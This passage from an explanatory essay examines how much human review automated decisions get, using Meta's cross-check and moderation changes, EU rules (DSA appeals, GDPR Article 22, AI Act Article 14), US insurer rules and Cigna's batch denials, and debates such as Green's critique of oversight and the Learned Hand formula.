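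By 2022 cross-check had a second part, which could include posts by any user. Software ranked posts that Meta was about to remove, using factors such as the chance of a mistake, the predicted reach and the sensitivity of the topic. This was closer to matching review to consequences, but the same regional teams had to review posts by users on the lists first. If nobody reviewed a post within two to four days, Meta removed it.

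The Board's figures suggest that this was the wrong priority. Reviewers reversed 70–80% of the decisions the software selected and 30–90% of those that came from the lists. The software therefore found likely mistakes more consistently, yet the posts it selected were the ones that went without review when time ran short. A reversal doesn't prove that the original decision was wrong, though, since the reviewer may have been too lenient. Meta gave the Board no evidence that cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones.

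Meta presented cross-check as protection for important voices, including journalists and people who speak out against hate. Although it had clear criteria for including business partners and government leaders, it had no systematic way to choose journalists or human rights defenders. Its highest severity label, "extremely high", meant that a mistake might reach the chief executive or chief operating officer. The Board concluded that Meta had designed the programme more to satisfy business concerns than to protect human rights.

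Meta was therefore matching review to consequences, but a large part of what it measured was harm to Meta itself. Wrongly removing a major customer's advertisement could rank as more serious than wrongly removing a massacre report posted by a user with few followers. A famous user's reach raises the stakes of both wrongly removing a post and leaving up a harmful one, so it is a good reason to review the post quickly but not to let it spread in the meantime.

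The Board made 32 recommendations. It asked Meta to hide or remove severe violations during further review, to employ enough people to review the posts it selected, and to give users who matter for human rights a separate queue so that they didn't compete with business partners. According to a March 2023 update to Meta's *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021), the company agreed to carry out 11 in full and 15 in part. It was still considering one and would take no further action on five.

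Cross-check still exists, though Meta renamed its list-based part in April 2024. Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*, which was still online in June 2026, promises time limits for reviews and more reviewers who speak the relevant language. It also says that only designated staff can add someone to a list, which most employees could do before September 2020. The lists included about 660,000 users and other entities in October 2021. Being a high-value advertiser is still one of the criteria for inclusion, partly "to protect revenue".

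### Less automatic enforcement for lesser violations

In January 2025, Meta changed how it enforces its rules for all users. It said its software would keep looking for illegal content and severe violations, but that it would rely more on user reports before acting on lesser ones. It also required more certainty, and sometimes several reviews, before removing posts.

This is a form of graded review, and it is attractive when up to a fifth of removals may be mistakes. But user reports are a weak way to find harm. People can only report posts they see, and members of a group that exists to bully a classmate may never report them. Meta itself says its reviewers used to spend most of their time on user reports, and too much of that time on posts that were harmless or not very severe. Meta continued to hide some lesser harms, such as bullying, from teenagers without waiting for a report.

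Meta reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by half between the end of 2024 and the end of March 2025. Its next report, *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), put the reduction at over 75%. These figures are hard to interpret. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* notes that Meta didn't explain how it calculated the first one. If Meta was counting mistakes, it could have halved them by removing half as many posts, with no improvement in accuracy. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, has made a similar criticism.

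Later reports give a better measure, precision, which is the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put it at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by mid-2026. If 10–20% of removals were mistakes in December 2024, precision was 80–90% then, so it has probably improved, though by less than the 75% figure might suggest. But a company can also raise precision by removing only the most obvious violations, so it also matters what happened to the harmful posts that stayed up.

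Meta measures violating content by prevalence, the share of all views that are of violating posts. *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) explains that a post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter the sample used to estimate prevalence as a post with one. Prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of violation after the change. On Facebook, bullying and harassment rose slightly at first, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%. Violent and graphic content rose much more.

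| Period | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such posts, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in how reviewers label the sample |
| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
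| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

The share of views roughly tripled in 18 months, but it is unclear how much of that came from the new policy. Meta attributes part of the early rise to its efforts to reduce mistakes. The largest jump came when Meta changed its labelling. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that AI would also help with the measurements, starting with the next report. Comparing the old and new labelling on the same sample of posts would separate a real increase from a change in measurement. Prevalence also doesn't account for severity within a category, so it can't show whether the worst posts became more or less common.

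The same report mentions that wrongful removals more than doubled for a very brief period in late 2025 because of a bug.

Meta is nonetheless automating more of its moderation. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (March 2026) reported that the company would cut back on the contractors who do much of its reviewing. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that people will still make the most complex and high-impact decisions. In an early test, AI found more than twice as much sexual solicitation as human reviewers, with over 60% fewer mistakes. If AI does as well in ordinary use, replacing people on that task would reduce harm. It would still be worth keeping enough moderators to audit the AI's decisions, including those to leave posts up.

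### Product changes that Meta called low-risk

A change to a platform's design can affect far more people than any single post. Meta's staff used to review new features before launch for risks to privacy, children and public debate. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, based on internal documents from 2025, reported that the company planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements. The team would then confirm that it had met them.

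Meta said that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and that people would still handle new and complex issues. But the documents showed that it was considering automation in areas including AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. It seems odd to call these areas low-risk as a whole, though a small change within one of them, such as a new colour for a reporting button, might be low-risk.

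The larger problem is that, under the plan, product teams would generally decide whether their own projects needed a human review. Zvika Krieger, who was Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that the company doesn't mainly judge them on privacy. It judges them partly on how quickly they launch products. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. Another former executive warned that harmful changes would be more likely to reach the public before anyone stopped them.

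A team that answers the questionnaire too optimistically could misroute its own project, and the AI would have little other information to use. Meta's code-review system has a stronger safeguard because it examines both the code and its origin. Krieger accepted that automation could streamline some reviews, and Katie Harbath, another former Meta employee, said it could cut duplicated work. Meta also said it audits the automated decisions.

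### Appeals that software can't decide alone

European Union law guarantees some human involvement after a moderation decision. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except small ones, to let users challenge decisions free of charge for at least six months. Platforms must decide these complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. Users can complain if a platform has restricted their posts or account, or if it left up a post they reported.

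The rule applies equally to a deleted joke and a disabled business account. In practice, though, people are more likely to appeal decisions that matter to them, so the cases that reach human reviewers tend to be more consequential. Reviewing only disputed decisions also makes human review affordable. However, some serious cases may be missed. Someone who depends on an account for their income will probably appeal, but a frightened victim of harassment may not, and a user who doesn't know about the right to appeal won't.

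Meta says people will continue to make the final decision when users appeal a disabled account. The EU rule is broader, since it also covers the removal of a single post. But the law doesn't specify how long a reviewer must spend on a complaint or whether they should see the software's reasoning first, so a platform could formally comply while its staff approved most of the original decisions with little scrutiny.

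Even a careful review on appeal comes after the platform has acted. An appeal works fairly well for a disabled account, because the owner can get back years of photos and contacts. It helps less when Meta restores a news report a week later, after most of the people who would have read it have lost interest.

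## Laws that require a person for consequential decisions

Some laws require a person to take part before certain decisions take effect. An appeal, by contrast, brings in a person only after a decision, and only if someone complains. Legislators who write these laws have to specify which decisions matter enough to require a person and what that person must do.

### Decisions that software makes alone

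The best-known rule of this kind is Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

An organisation may automate a significant decision only if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

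In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered who had made a decision. The German credit agency SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked about it, SCHUFA gave her the score but would not disclose how it was weighted, and argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

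The court held that such a score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer's application in almost all cases. If the score had counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, nobody would have had to explain it, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the bank wouldn't have known how SCHUFA calculated the score.

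The ruling depends on how banks behave, as Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out. The same score might not count as a decision if lenders often departed from it. A high rate of agreement is imperfect evidence that people aren't using their own judgment. A loan officer who reads every file carefully may still refuse nearly everyone with a very poor score, just as a doctor may be right to override nine in ten drug alerts.

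Article 22 also gives organisations a reason to add a person who does very little, since a decision with human involvement isn't "solely" automated. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in 2018 guidance, which requires human review to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court examined how Uber had deactivated several drivers for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their role little more than symbolic.

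The UK loosened its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations can let software alone make most significant decisions without relying on one of the three exceptions, but they must tell people about the decision and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so a token signature shouldn't be enough to avoid these duties.

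The UK therefore relies more on review after the decision. Like moderation appeals, this review misses people who don't complain. The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR. They were still in the legislative process in July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), and disagreement among governments had delayed a vote.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sorts systems by their intended purpose and has two high-risk groups. The first is AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, where a failure could endanger someone. The second is AI for uses listed in an annex to the Act, including hiring, education, credit, law enforcement and biometric identification.

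Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) describes draft guidelines in which the Commission confirmed that human involvement doesn't change a system's category. Software that ranks job applicants stays high-risk even if a recruiter reads every application. This removes the incentive that Article 22 creates to add a token reviewer.

A provider, usually the company that develops the system, can claim an exemption for some systems on the list. The European Commission's *Article 6* gives four grounds:

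- The system does a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It does a preparatory task.

Procedural tasks in the draft guidelines include turning unstructured text into structured data, according to the law firm Freshfields. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate, for example, their work performance or reliability. Software that converts CVs to a standard format could therefore be exempt, unless it also scores the applicants.

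Preparatory work done by AI can still determine the outcome. If AI summarises an asylum interview and leaves out a threat to the applicant's life, an official who reads only the summary won't know about the threat. The exemption isn't meant for systems that materially influence a decision, but the provider is the first to judge whether its system does. Like Meta's product teams, the provider has a reason to choose the category with lighter requirements.

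Providers must document their reasoning and register the exempted system in an EU database. The Commission wanted to drop the registration requirement, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that lawmakers kept it. That seems wise, because regulators can't audit a sample of exempted systems unless they know which ones exist. The draft guidelines also limit providers' ability to avoid the rules by dividing an AI agent into parts. Freshfields explains that only genuinely separable components with strictly procedural or preparatory functions may stay outside the high-risk category.

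### What the overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires oversight of high-risk AI systems to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias.

These requirements mostly concern what a person is able to do. Article 14 doesn't generally require anyone to approve each output, and it sets no minimum catch rate. A company could warn its recruiters about automation bias and give them an override button without knowing whether the recruiters ever catch a mistake. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether the oversight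 works. Only the experiments could show whether reviewers are approving outputs without checking them.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on a street camera with a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. According to the Act's preamble, this is because a wrong match can have serious consequences.

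A second check may add less than it seems to, because the software picks out people who look like the person on the watchlist, and the same lookalike may well fool both reviewers. If each reviewer wrongly confirmed one false match in five and their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only one in 25. If they tended to make the same mistakes, both would confirm more. The preamble also allows the person operating the system to be one of the two reviewers, and that person may already have formed an opinion.

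The exception for police, border and asylum authorities is more worrying. They don't need the second person if EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate. A false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the law permits less review in some of the cases where a mistake could do the most harm. The need for speed could justify this in an emergency, such as a search for an armed attacker, but the exception isn't limited to emergencies.

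### Which duties apply in December 2026

The AI Act's duties on human oversight do not apply yet. They were due to start for the listed uses in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Its preamble cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the current dates.

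| Rules | Start date | In force on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First bans on certain AI practices | February 2, 2025 | Yes |
| Transparency about AI use | August 2, 2026 | Yes, for most systems |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes without consent or child abuse material | December 2, 2026 | Yes |
| High-risk rules for listed uses, including Article 14 | December 2, 2027 | No |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 | No |

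Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start won't have to comply unless their design changes significantly. A bank could therefore buy a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and use it for years without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

Until then, Article 22 of the GDPR is the main general EU rule that can require a person in decisions about loans or jobs. It applies whether or not the software counts as AI.

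### Classifying a system and grading its outputs

The AI Act puts a whole system in a category, whereas graded review can treat two outputs of the same system differently. Dinstein and Kim, in an article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, give the example of a customer-service chatbot. They suggest that answering a question about where to find a form needs only periodic oversight, while approving a reimbursement may need a person.

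Classifying the system is practical for regulators, who can inspect a list of systems but not billions of outputs. It also makes providers think about safety before selling anything, and it doesn't depend on software to detect which of its own outputs are dangerous.

But a system's risk category is a crude guide to where reviewers should spend their time. A high-risk hiring system may send routine confirmations as well as reject applicants. If the employer checks both equally, reviewers have less time for the rejections, where mistakes matter more. An ordinary AI office assistant may fall outside the high-risk list, in which case the Act's oversight duties wouldn't cover even a seriously harmful email it drafted, such as one wrongly accusing an employee of theft.

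The word "commensurate" allows some outputs of a high-risk system to receive closer review than others. For example, an employer could have a recruiter study every rejection near the cut-off and a random sample of the rest. The Act permits this but does not require it, so how well the outputs are sorted depends largely on the provider and the employer.

### Insurers that need a clinician to say no

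Some US states require a person to make some of a system's decisions but not others. Health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before agreeing to pay for it. California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, lets software approve a request but not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the relevant field may make those decisions, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

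Treating denials more strictly than approvals makes sense because a wrong approval usually costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can leave a patient untreated. A doctor has also normally judged the treatment necessary before the request arrives, so an automated denial would overrule that judgment. Approving an unnecessary operation can still do harm, but at least the doctor who ordered it knows the patient.

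The California rule doesn't cover every refusal. For instance, an insurer can still use software to reject a claim because the patient's plan excludes the treatment, and a mistake about that could be just as harmful.

Medicare, the US government's insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, began a pilot called WISeR in six states in January 2026. Technology companies use AI to help screen requests for services that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and some knee operations. Under the rules at launch, a licensed clinician had to make any decision to refuse a request, and doctors could resubmit refused requests.

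The pilot also limited the harm from wrong decisions by excluding emergency care and services where a long delay would put patients at substantial risk. Utah's prescription pilots similarly restrict what the AI may handle. But the WISeR companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves, adjusted for quality, so they can gain from a wrong refusal that nobody challenges. They also supply the clinicians who are supposed to prevent wrong refusals. Medicare could reduce this conflict by having independent clinicians review a random sample of refusals.

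### Cigna's 1.2-second signatures

A rule that a doctor must sign a denial doesn't guarantee that the doctor reads the claim. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, March 2023) describes PxDx, a system at the insurer Cigna. PxDx checked the tests and procedures on a claim against those Cigna accepted for the diagnosis. If they didn't match, a Cigna doctor could sign the denial in a batch with many others.

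Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A few claims may have received careful reviews, but even if the doctors had spent all 100 hours on five-minute reviews, they could have examined only 1,200 claims, or 0.4% of the total. More than 70 doctors would have had to work full-time for those two months to give every claim five minutes.

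Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx used simple sorting technology rather than AI to speed up payment for common, relatively inexpensive tests and treatments. It also said PxDx didn't deny anyone care, because the review took place after treatment.

The last point matters most for how much review the claims needed. A patient whose claim Cigna wrongly denied faced a bill, such as the $350 one patient owed for a vitamin D test, rather than an untreated illness. That supports lighter review, although a surprise bill may discourage someone from having the next test. Whether PxDx counts as AI matters much less, because a doctor can rubber-stamp a simple rule's output as easily as a language model's.

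Cigna's defence doesn't explain what the doctors' signatures were for. 1.2 seconds was far too short for a doctor to check whether a patient's records showed that an unusual test was necessary. If the records could not have changed the decision, the signature added nothing, and asking the clinic whether it had entered the wrong diagnosis would have been more useful.

SB 1120 goes further than a rule that only requires a signature, because the clinician must consider the patient's own circumstances. A regulator would still need to check that this happened. It could use insurers' logs to see how long each denial took, and planted claims that a doctor should approve to see whether anyone was reading them. A 2025 Arizona law requires an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and exercise independent judgement, which is also hard to enforce without such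 evidence.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, argues that rules like these can make matters worse. His *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies. Some restrict decisions that are solely automated, some stress that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, and others require meaningful human input.

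Green argues that the evidence suggests people can't reliably do what the policies expect, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes. Green also argues that the promise of oversight makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable. An agency can adopt it because an official will have the final say, and the agency and vendor can blame that official when something goes wrong. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) includes another practical problem, that overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review.

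Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan before the agency adopted the algorithm.

The first step of the argument has a good deal of support, including from outside government. Radiologists, physicians and coding-agent users all missed errors in the tests described earlier. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports a similar problem. In its experiment, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one, so their oversight didn't prevent the discrimination.

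Other experiments are less discouraging. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than identical advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, but the civil servants in the third showed no such pattern. The researchers suspect that a recent scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits had made the civil servants more alert.

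The two sets of results are compatible, because people may trust an algorithm no more than an expert and still fail to notice when either is wrong. The Dutch results do suggest that overseers' performance depends on what they know and expect, so better training and design could help. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, suggests making judges enter their reasoning before they see a risk score and then reconcile any difference. That should reduce the influence of a wrong score, but it takes longer and is practical only when there are few enough cases.

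The claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because a survey of policies can show what they require but not whether agencies would have rejected the same algorithms without the promise of oversight. Agencies might have adopted them anyway, with nobody able to override the results. A person can also be useful without catching many errors, by explaining a decision to the applicant or hearing facts missing from the data.

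Green's concern still applies. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, observes that a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in US rules for government AI. Green's demand for evidence would improve those rules even if agencies skipped the public vote. If an agency had to measure the share of AI errors its reviewers catch before launching a system, it would learn whether human review works as a safeguard.

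### The Learned Hand formula

Legislators can also leave the amount of review to negligence law, under which courts decide after an injury whether someone took reasonable care. US courts sometimes use a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. The judge, Learned Hand, reasoned that a party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution when:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. The right-hand side is the expected loss, so the formula supports more care where a mistake would do more damage.

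As written, the formula assumes that the precaution always works. Applying it to human review requires multiplying P × L by the catch rate, which gives the earlier rule for whether to review a single output.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 10% of an insurer's denials of $350 claims are wrong, and a doctor who reads the file for five minutes catches 80% of those. Each review prevents an average of $28 in wrongly refused payments. At $200 an hour, the doctor's five minutes cost about $17, so the review is worthwhile. But the insurer would pay the $17 and also lose the $28 it would have kept without the review, so it has no financial reason to do the review unless a court or regulator gives it one.

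Courts would struggle to find the real numbers for the formula. Htin points out that a hospital may use AI because it detects tumours that people can't see. A clinician then couldn't verify the image, and B, the burden of the precaution, would approach infinity. This is a sound objection to requiring that check, but a court can still apply the formula to other precautions the hospital could take, such as a second scan or a biopsy before surgery.

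The probability of an AI failure is uncertain to outsiders because companies may keep failures in internal logs or behind confidentiality agreements. Htin proposes requiring organisations that use AI to report major failures and near misses to a central database. Without such data, a court may infer from the accident itself that whoever was in charge was careless.

The person these laws require is often the reviewer. Htin uses the term "liability sponge" for someone who absorbs the blame for a system's failure. Htin's example is the safety driver of a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the driver had been streaming a television show. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family.

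The driver's inattention was a serious failure, but the company chose to rely on one person watching a system that rarely needed help. Htin would therefore place duties on companies too. Companies that use AI would have to design the reviewer's job around what people can do and train reviewers for failures. Developers would have to show that their systems are robust, and both groups would have to keep monitoring the systems. In a case over a batch of insurance denials, a court could then examine both the doctor who signed them and the insurer's decision to allow only seconds per claim.

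Even a well-designed negligence standard has an effect only when someone sues. A family may sue after a death, but a patient with a $350 bill is unlikely to hire a lawyer. An insurer could wrongly deny thousands of small claims and face little risk in court unless patients sued together or a regulator intervened.
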